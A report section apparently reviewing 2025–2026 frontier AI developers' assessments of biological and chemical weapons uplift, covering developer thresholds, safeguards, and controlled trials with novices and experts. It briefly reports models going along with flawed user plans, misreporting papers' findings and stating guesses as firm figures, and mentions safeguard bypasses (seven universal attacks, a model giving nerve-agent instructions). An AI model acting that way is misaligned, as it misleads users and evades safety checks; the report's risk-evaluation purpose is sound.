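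The rating still changed OpenAI's basis for releasing models. In April, OpenAI had said it was confident in releasing them because of the models' own limitations. From July, it had to rely on safeguards to keep users from getting dangerous help. The UK's AI Security Institute tested those safeguards before the release and found seven universal attacks, all of which OpenAI patched, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

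### Google's warning and its reversal

Google DeepMind reached a similar decision on 1 August 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, to warn that a model may be approaching that level. At the time, a model reached the critical level for CBRN weapons if it could significantly assist someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties compared with having no generative AI.

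In its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google said that the model had reached the alert threshold and that Google could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Google based this decision mainly on the model's general capabilities and on red-teaming by eight internal and seven external experts. It asked the experts how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the attacker's chances without the model, but estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Google published none of their numerical estimates.

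Other results were less worrying. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry test that Google reported, but its longer answers didn't consistently get a user through all the most difficult steps. Outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would recognise. Google released the model with extra filters, monitoring of use and the power to close accounts.

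In November, Google reversed its assessment, reporting in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that later analysis confirmed Deep Think had not reached the critical level. It also placed the newer Gemini 3 Pro below even the alert threshold, although that model did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, particularly on the cloning puzzles, and about as well on the Virology Capabilities Test.

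Google gave a model with better scores a less worrying assessment, partly because it had changed the definition. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its critical levels. A model now reaches the CBRN level only if its uplift leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale, so Google also considers how likely the help is to cause real harm. The company thinks this reflects the actual risk better than measuring a model's abilities alone.

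Google also had some new evidence. Experts compared Gemini 3 Pro's help against prepared summaries of what an attacker could find online, and concluded the model mostly saved time. Outside testers thought it might save trained users time but would help less trained people very little and sometimes hinder them. Google also considered preliminary results from an external wet-lab trial with novices, which had included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

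Google's reversal is defensible, since saving an attacker some reading is less serious than enabling an attack that would otherwise fail. But Google did not publish the analysis that cleared Deep Think or its estimates of expected harm, which it described as highly uncertain. So outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from the new definition. Google kept its safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. In April 2026 it added another set of levels, called tracked capability levels, which makes its assessments even harder to compare over time.

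### Developers that published less

xAI released Grok 4 a week before ChatGPT agent, without any safety information. Outside testers then found that it would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents, as Transformer reported. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but had not published the results.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, came about six weeks after the release. The company reported scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, BioLP-bench and the text-only Virology Capabilities Test, but did not place the model in any risk category, according to a comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes a CBRN assessment under a newer framework.

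SecureBio's results suggest that Grok 4 had about as much practical biology knowledge as o3 and GPT-5. It scored slightly higher than both on the molecular biology test and lower on World-Class Biology. The companies therefore treated these models differently because their own policies differed, and an attacker could choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

Meta said that experts had helped it test whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase malicious actors' ability to carry out CBRN attacks. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta published no results, methods or risk rating. It also found no mention of biological or chemical testing for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. This doesn't establish that the three Chinese companies ran no tests, or that their models were dangerous. The lack of results matters most for open-weight models such as Llama 4 and R1, because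 their developers cannot withdraw them after release.

The table gives each developer's latest published position on the named model, based on the sources discussed here. Several developers have since released newer models.

| Developer and model | Position as of | Who tested | What the developer published | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic, Deloitte, SecureBio and others | Scores and some limits | Could not rule out its ASL-3 threshold |
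| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI, SecureBio, Signature Science and seven invited experts | Scores and summaries of expert opinion | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | OpenAI and SecureBio | Scores | Treated as High, though still "on the cusp" |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | November 2025 | Google and unnamed outside groups | Benchmark scores and summaries | Critical level not reached, after an earlier failure to rule it out |
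| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Google and unnamed outside groups | Benchmark scores and summaries | Below the alert threshold |
| xAI, Grok 4 | August 2025 | xAI, and SecureBio for OpenAI's report | Benchmark scores | No risk category |
| Meta, Llama 4 | November 2025 | Meta, with outside experts | A statement that it had run tests | None published |
| DeepSeek R1, Z.ai GLM-4.6, Alibaba Qwen3-Max | November 2025 | None reported | Nothing on biology or chemistry | None published |

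### How much the agreement proves

Within about ten weeks in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model with stronger safeguards because they were unsure whether the model could seriously help a non-expert attacker. The companies had trained their models separately, so one company's unusual training data or methods can't explain the concern. SecureBio's similar scores for OpenAI's and xAI's models also suggest that this level of biological knowledge had become common in leading developers' models.

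Anthropic, OpenAI and Google developed their models separately, but their decisions were less independent. Anthropic and OpenAI both used SecureBio and Signature Science, and all three companies relied on some of the same benchmarks. If scores on the Virology Capabilities Test overstate how useful a model would be in a laboratory, they could have misled all three companies in the same way. OpenAI and Google also knew about Anthropic's decision when they made their own, which would have made it harder for them to justify releasing a similar model without extra safeguards.

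The three companies' failure to rule out the danger does not show that it exists. Determining whether the models had crossed the companies' thresholds required measuring how much they helped people with the practical work, but none of the three companies reported a laboratory trial in which novices used the model it was about to release.

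## Controlled trials with novices, 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, while OpenAI and Google were deciding how to rate their new models, the non-profit Active Site ran a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which novices attempted real laboratory work. One group of 77 used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and another group of 76 had only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers call the trial the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

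The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation paid for the trial, so it is probably the study that Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

### How the Active Site trial worked

Participants could have at most two weeks of prior hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half studied a biological subject. Most were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to the two groups. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

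The group with models could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4 and o3 from the start and GPT-5 from August, all without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before random assignment. The control group's devices blocked chatbots and AI search summaries, and only four of its members reported using AI to help with the study.

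The five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The first was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids (molecular cloning), and using cells to produce a harmless virus. The fifth was measuring an amount of RNA. Staff provided the goals, a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols. Participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

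Before the trial began, Active Site registered its main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. This prevented the researchers from later choosing a measure that gave more favorable results.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
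| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and people with models also succeeded at it about six days earlier on average and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at cell culture with models and 63% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). That result is less reliable because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and because leaving out people who dropped out can make the two groups less comparable. Still, people with models were both faster and more successful at cell culture, and a real benefit there is more likely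 than not.

### How much nine completions can show

Active Site had expected many more people to finish. Its pilot simulations suggested that 19% of the control group and 40% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, and it chose the size of the trial to detect a gap that wide. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine people finished in total, so two more completions in the group with models would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

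The interval around the main result is therefore consistent with the model cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. According to Hong and colleagues, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completion. A new trial would need about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

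In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and at the core tasks by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They estimated the probability of any benefit on a typical task at about 86%.

A modest benefit therefore seems likely and a very large one unlikely. The upper end of 2.62 is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable in a "real-world" trial, and well below the fivefold increase it associated with significant additional risk. But the pooled estimate assumes that five rather different tasks are similar enough to predict the benefit on a sixth, and five tasks are little evidence for that.

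Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps within the tasks. People with models were ahead at 21 of them, including every step of molecular cloning except the last. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence of a benefit than it would be if the steps were independent. Someone who never starts a task also fails every later step in it, so a small early lead can produce a long run of favourable comparisons. An analysis of how far each person got, which avoids this problem, put the probability of a benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

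The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or carry the product of one task into the next. The cloning was simpler than usual, and the virus was easier to make than influenza. Models might have helped with some of the missing work, such as planning and buying equipment, so not every omission makes the estimate of uplift too high.

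### The pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which OpenAI had named in 2024 as its partner for a wet-lab study. The researchers asked ten employees with no wet-lab experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a task that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

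Three of the five participants with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about half the time. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four of five with o1 and two of five without it, although the paper lists the control group's total as three. Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

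The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. In early practice sessions, people working with a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. This problem seemed to go away with o1, but o1's answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that trials like this should focus on how people use the models, because participants vary too much for tests of statistical significance to make sense. The Active Site trial suggests that this goes too far. Its main result was inconclusive, but it was large enough to show that a very large effect was unlikely, which a trial of ten people could not have done. Romero-Severson and colleagues also advised dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt separately. That advice looks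 better, since most of the larger trial's findings came from individual tasks and steps.

### The trial on computers

Novices gained much more from models when the tasks involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of questions and computer tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some participants could use several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They were 4.16 times as accurate as participants with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

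A post on the study, *Novice Uplift?*, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. If those figures are right, the models added about 12 percentage points, and people who had them still got most of the answers wrong. The ratio of the two figures is about 3.4. Rounding can't explain the difference from the published 4.16, which may be an odds ratio or an adjusted average.

Experts had answered four of the tests without AI, and the novices with models beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. This is a striking result for people with backgrounds in subjects like English and philosophy, but only ten such participants did the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had a scientific or technical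 background and could program, and typically did one computer task each. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have been less than the novices had.

Zhang and colleagues also report some problems with the design. A few participants found published questions and answers online, and some had tested language models before, which most novices would not have done. Everyone received the scientific paper behind one long virology task, which probably reduced the gain from having a model. Safeguards seem to have been little obstacle, since about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses.

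Many of the novices would have done better by copying a model's answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 had scored 44% on its own, while novices with access to o3 and other models scored 28%. Models alone also did better than novices using them on several other tests. The participants either did not prompt the models in a way that drew out their best answers or did not recognise correct answers.

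### Why the laboratory gain was smaller

The difference between 4.16 and 1.42 is partly arithmetic. More than half the control group succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8. The models' benefit on that task was about 14 percentage points, slightly more than the average in the computer trial. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, September 2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study.

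But the baseline doesn't fully explain why models made so little difference. Only 7% to 18% of the control group succeeded at the three hardest laboratory tasks, which left plenty of room for improvement, yet models changed those rates by between minus 3 and plus 6 percentage points. The UK institute's trial had also found that models helped participants a lot with writing protocols, so something prevented good written answers from leading to successful experiments.

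The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that text can't teach. This helps explain why so few people in either group finished. It explains less well why the group with models did no better overall, since both groups lacked the same skills. If models failed to help because they can't teach manual skill, they should have helped least with the most hands-on work. But the clearest gain was in cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. There was no gain in molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty is choosing the right DNA pieces and materials before the lab work begins.

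The control group's results also count against the strongest version of this explanation. Biologists traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor, yet 55% of the control group managed it without one. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos may have taught some of the physical skills that chatbots could not. Both groups could watch them, which would have reduced the advantage of having a model.

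The computer trial is good evidence that participants used the models poorly, because they got less out of the models than the models could provide. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture for advice, although this count leaves out pictures sent to Claude. Participants also had to work out what to ask, which benchmark questions don't require.

However, people who used the models more did not clearly do better at cell culture. Heavier use went with somewhat higher odds of success, but the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.71 to 2.73, and there was no sign that sending more pictures helped. Previous experience with chatbots made no clear difference either. In the UK institute's unpublished laboratory studies, heavier users had been more likely to succeed. Neither comparison is randomised, and participants may ask more questions because their work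 is going badly. Amount of use is also a poor measure of skill with a model, since someone who asks fifty vague questions uses it more than someone who asks five good ones.

The explanation that models gave **wrong advice** fits the cloning results best. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

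Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) support this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of participants' transcripts. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Their main example is a mid-2025 model that recommended both the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, errors that manual skill could not have overcome.

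Changes in the participants' opinions fit this account. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without them became more confident that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the work doesn't seem to have become harder for one group than for the other.

Wrong advice from a model is hard to distinguish from poor use by participants, because a vague question can produce a bad answer. Putting the same questions to a better model can separate the two. If its answers are right, the participants had asked well enough and the error came from the older model. Rodriguez and colleagues show that a 2026 model recommended the correct fragments and method where the mid-2025 one failed, and that advice became more accurate over that period. This suggests that a good part of the problem was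 in the models.

Chan and colleagues, however, describe three laboratory checks in which instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini correctly directed a robot to assemble DNA. Active Site's participants also had access to o4-mini. The tasks differed, but a mid-2025 model could evidently do related work when specialists set it up with the right tools. The most likely explanation for the cloning result is that the models made many mistakes in ordinary conversation and novices could not catch them.

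### What 2026 models might change

If wrong advice was the main obstacle in cloning, better models could soon change the main result. In the group with models, 14 people produced the virus but only 4 completed all three core tasks, so most of the 14 must have failed at cloning. In the control group, 9 people produced the virus and 5 of them completed all three tasks. If better advice had enabled all 14 to succeed at cloning, the completion rate would have been 18%, about 2.8 times the control group's, without any improvement in the other tasks. Even perfect advice would not let everyone succeed, because people still make manual mistakes, but failures in this one task could have greatly lowered the overall rate.

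More accurate answers to standard questions may not be enough when an experiment fails for an unfamiliar reason. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, tested this with 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent saw the records available at the time and chose the next step, which the researchers graded against the laboratory's actual decision. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

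These results come from a company's own benchmark, with one attempt per task. A choice that differs from the laboratory's is not always a bad one, and the decisions were harder than most that a novice would face when following an established procedure. Still, the effect of the hints suggests that the same model might be much more useful to a trained biologist, who could often supply such a hint, than to a novice, who usually could not.

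Only a new trial can show how much 2026 models help in practice, and such trials are slow. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped set it up. The main shortage was of people who could run it, especially on the operational side, rather than of money. By the time the results came out, developers had released newer models than the ones participants had used. Researchers repeating the trial would also have to decide how much to teach participants about using the models, since four hours of training may teach them less than a motivated person could learn. The result could change estimates of risk considerably. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat with a doubled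 likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Active Site has said it wants to repeat the study and has suggested including more experienced groups, such as doctoral students. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published wet-lab trial with 2026 models, and none that compares trained biologists with and without a model. The nearest evidence comes from projects such as CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents for planning gene editing. Chan and colleagues report that junior researchers used it to carry out successful experiments, but we can't tell from that how they would have done without it. Trained people have less to learn from a model than novices do, and they are much more likely to notice when it recommends the wrong piece of DNA.

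## 2026: the question moves from novices to experts

By 2026, whether a new model could help a novice make a known weapon had little effect on which safeguards Anthropic used, because the company was already putting its ASL-3 classifiers on every new frontier model. A model that helped novices more would get the same safeguards, and Anthropic would still want good evidence before removing them from one that tests showed helped less. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the exact answer "less load-bearing" once protections are in place. It now assumes that a strong new model is over the novice threshold unless it finds compelling evidence otherwise.

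This argument is about decisions and adds nothing to the Active Site trial's findings on how much novices gain. It also depends on the safeguards working, and it doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

Help for experts could still change what a developer has to do. The 2025 classifiers block a narrow range of material, mostly on known weapons. A trained biologist working on something new would ask questions that look much like ordinary research. Blocking those questions would also block many legitimate scientists, so a developer needs a stronger reason to do it.

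### How the thresholds became CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April and was the first model Anthropic assessed under it, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the model's system card. The new version puts less weight on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall level of risk, which Anthropic now describes in regular reports covering all its models.

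The thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing novel weapons of this kind. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team with such a model could do everything from designing an agent to deploying it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

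Before 2026, the higher threshold was called CBRN-4. A blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), quotes part of its definition: raising a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. The post objects that a model could help a state a lot and still fall below this threshold if the programme didn't reach the first tier.

The objection also applies to CB-2, and it became stronger when the threshold's wording changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, records that the earlier text was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3 of the policy, a model must instead substitute for a world-leading specialist to meet the threshold. Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

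That description is hard to accept. A model can help a team a great deal without replacing a specialist, so fewer models will meet the new definition. The new wording appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, twelve days before the system card for Mythos 5, the first model for which the difference clearly mattered. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the wording to clear Mythos 5, and the new version is more specific, which makes it easier to test. But a model that stays below the current CB-2 threshold might have crossed the earlier one.

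### Trials with biologists

When Anthropic judged in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 was below the higher threshold, CBRN-4, it had not run a controlled trial with experts. It ran one for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Biologists with doctorates worked on a virology planning task, and those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. The plans still contained critical errors, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not reach CBRN-4.

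The trial for Mythos Preview had 33 participants with doctoral-level training. Some had only the internet, and others had one of several models. Those with Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the internet-only group. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged no plan fully viable.

The second result is a gain of 27 percentage points, or a ratio of about 1.7. That is lower than the 1.97 for Opus 4.5, an older and weaker model. The drop doesn't mean that progress reversed, because the tasks or the marking may have changed, and the two ratios can't be compared without both control scores.

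The trial was small, with 33 people split into several groups, but the statistically significant difference is fairly good evidence that the model substantially improved experts' written plans. In OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 two years earlier, experts gained less than one point out of ten, and that difference was not statistically significant. Refusals can't explain why the two results differ, because OpenAI's experts also had a version of the model that answered dangerous questions.

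The meaning of the missing 0.36 is less clear. A plan with one fatal mistake fails if followed as written, but an expert might notice and correct the mistake once the work began, which a novice probably would not. The finding that no plan was fully viable is therefore less reassuring about biologists with doctorates than it was about novices.

### Mythos 5, a close decision

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to selected partners. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 and judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

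The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates were each paired with someone skilled in using language models and given 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

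Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to establish that. If the ranking were pure chance, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so we don't know how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The graders estimated the time saved rather than measuring it.

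Anthropic also asked five teams of three to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, though less in obtaining and producing an agent. Anthropic reported no internet-only teams for comparison, so the uplift ratings rest on the participants' own impressions. All five teams settled on the same class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps. A similar exercise in chemistry had a control group of only three people.

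Specialists who questioned the model said it was the strongest they had evaluated. Several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. The specialists also found that it tended to propose complicated designs instead of simpler ones that were more likely to work, underestimated how often laboratory steps fail, and sometimes made errors that would ruin a project if nobody caught them.

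### What the computer tests could add

Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on two tests of biological design. In one, Mythos 5 received RNA sequences with measured scores, without being told what the scores meant. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score higher. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Mythos 5 designed better sequences than three-quarters of them and made better predictions than nine in ten.

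In the other test, models had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus shell, of a type used in gene therapy, would assemble correctly. The test had no human score for comparison. Some earlier models did worse when they received training data from a related but different virus, apparently because they relied on it too heavily. Mythos 5 did not do worse with this data, which Anthropic saw as a sign of better scientific judgement.

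Both tests used unpublished data, so the models can't have memorised the answers. The results are good evidence that a model can do a well-defined design task as well as a highly paid specialist, but much weaker evidence about developing a weapon, which has no scoring function and involves many steps that a computer can't check. Anthropic describes good results on these tests as necessary but not sufficient for the ability to design novel sequences.

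The older tests for known threats had stopped separating the leading models. The table gives Anthropic's scores from its 2026 system cards.

| Model | Long virology task 1 | Long virology task 2 | Virology Capabilities Test, old version | Virology Capabilities Test, updated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 81% | – | 57% | – |
| Mythos 5 (June) | 77% | 91% | 56% | 59% |
| Opus 5 (July) | 80% | 87% | 59% | 55% |
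| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 81% | 87% | – | 58% |

Mythos 5 lost points on the first virology task partly because it wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn points under the rubric. Opus 5 scored three points higher than Mythos 5 on the old version of the Virology Capabilities Test and four points lower on the updated one. Gaps this small depend on how Anthropic runs the test, so they can't show which model is more dangerous.

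### Why Anthropic did not declare CB-2

Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, the model was weak at open-ended ideas. It combined published knowledge well but rarely suggested anything reviewers considered new. Second, it had poor strategic judgement. It went along with whatever approach the user proposed, even after detecting flaws in it, and missed how errors add up over a long programme. Anthropic added that models generally do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best results from one takes expertise in both science and language models.

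These are good reasons to think that Mythos 5 could not replace a world-leading specialist, but weaker reasons to think that it wouldn't help a team of good scientists, because they can supply their own ideas and reject bad advice. Anthropic wrote that the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a novel weapon and materially increase the team's chances of success. It also thought that the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

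So the outcome depends heavily on whether CB-2 is about replacing experts or assisting them. It would have been much harder to argue that Mythos 5 fell short under the earlier wording, which was about assisting teams with expert backing.

Another limitation is that Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it doesn't know whether they would have worked. The reviewers may have approved designs that would fail or rejected unusual ones that would succeed.

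Anthropic acted as if the threshold might be close. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that send advanced biology questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, and started a programme to give vetted researchers access to the full model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic conceded that it had put coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner. It rated the remaining risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

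### Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic used only automated tests for Claude Opus 5. It did no expert red-teaming or uplift trial because it judged that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5. But Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better, so Anthropic needed other evidence to conclude that Opus 5 was the weaker model. Its main example was a small experiment in protein design.

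Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. In one attempt, Opus 5 gave up on distinguishing the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In its other attempt, it delivered no designs and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic said Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

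The experiment is more like real research than a question test, and the difference between the two models was large. But it included only one run of Mythos 5 and two of an early version of Opus 5. A fault like endless checking might also disappear with better instructions or in a later version, and a human user could tell the model to move on. Three runs are weak grounds for skipping the human trials, which Anthropic otherwise treats as its most informative evidence. The decision mattered because Opus 5 got the same safeguards as Opus 4.8, not the broader biology restrictions on Fable 5.

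Anthropic resumed the human tests for Mythos 5.1 in September. Experts rated the model's uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. Anthropic said no expert had yet rated any of its models 4.

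In September the company also repeated the rice exercise, with two specialist and three generalist teams. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With so few teams, a change in ranking since June is to be expected. Both rounds are consistent with a small remaining advantage for specialists. In September, they noticed that two parts of a design conflicted, which the model had not mentioned. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would be impossible without the model.

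Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had the same two weaknesses as Mythos 5, and identified two more. The model almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found. It also presented guesses as firm figures and wrote plans that ignored limits on staff or laboratory space. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught these mistakes, while others kept them in their work. This fits the Active Site trial, where novices followed wrong advice about DNA. It suggests that the gap between what experts and novices get out of a model may persist as models improve.

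The ratings may be too low, because the experts used an early version trained not to refuse, and Anthropic suspects that its faults were somewhat worse than those of the finished model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points to a broader problem, which is that the decision depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with people. Automated tests are easy to repeat but no longer settle the question, and tests with people have only a handful of participants. A developer releasing several new models a year will be tempted to skip the human tests whenever a model looks similar to the last one.

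Anthropic also treated Opus 5.5, its next large release, as CB-1 and kept it below CB-2. The company thought the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to attackers who could not otherwise develop a weapon, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up those who could. It later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, also a smaller model, the same protections as Opus 5.

### SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models

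OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-2 is its Critical threshold, which covers enabling experts to create highly dangerous new threats. SecureBio tested two of OpenAI's 2026 models before release, with OpenAI's content filters switched off. It had access to the first, GPT-5.5, for a week in April. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the second, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations on 26 June. SecureBio measured what the models could do and left the rating to OpenAI.

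| SecureBio test | Human experts | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol, pre-release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | 41.4% | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.4% | 48.0% | 56.2% | about 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 30.8% | 53.7% | 64.7% | – |
| World-Class Biology | – | 47.6% | 53.2% | 68% |

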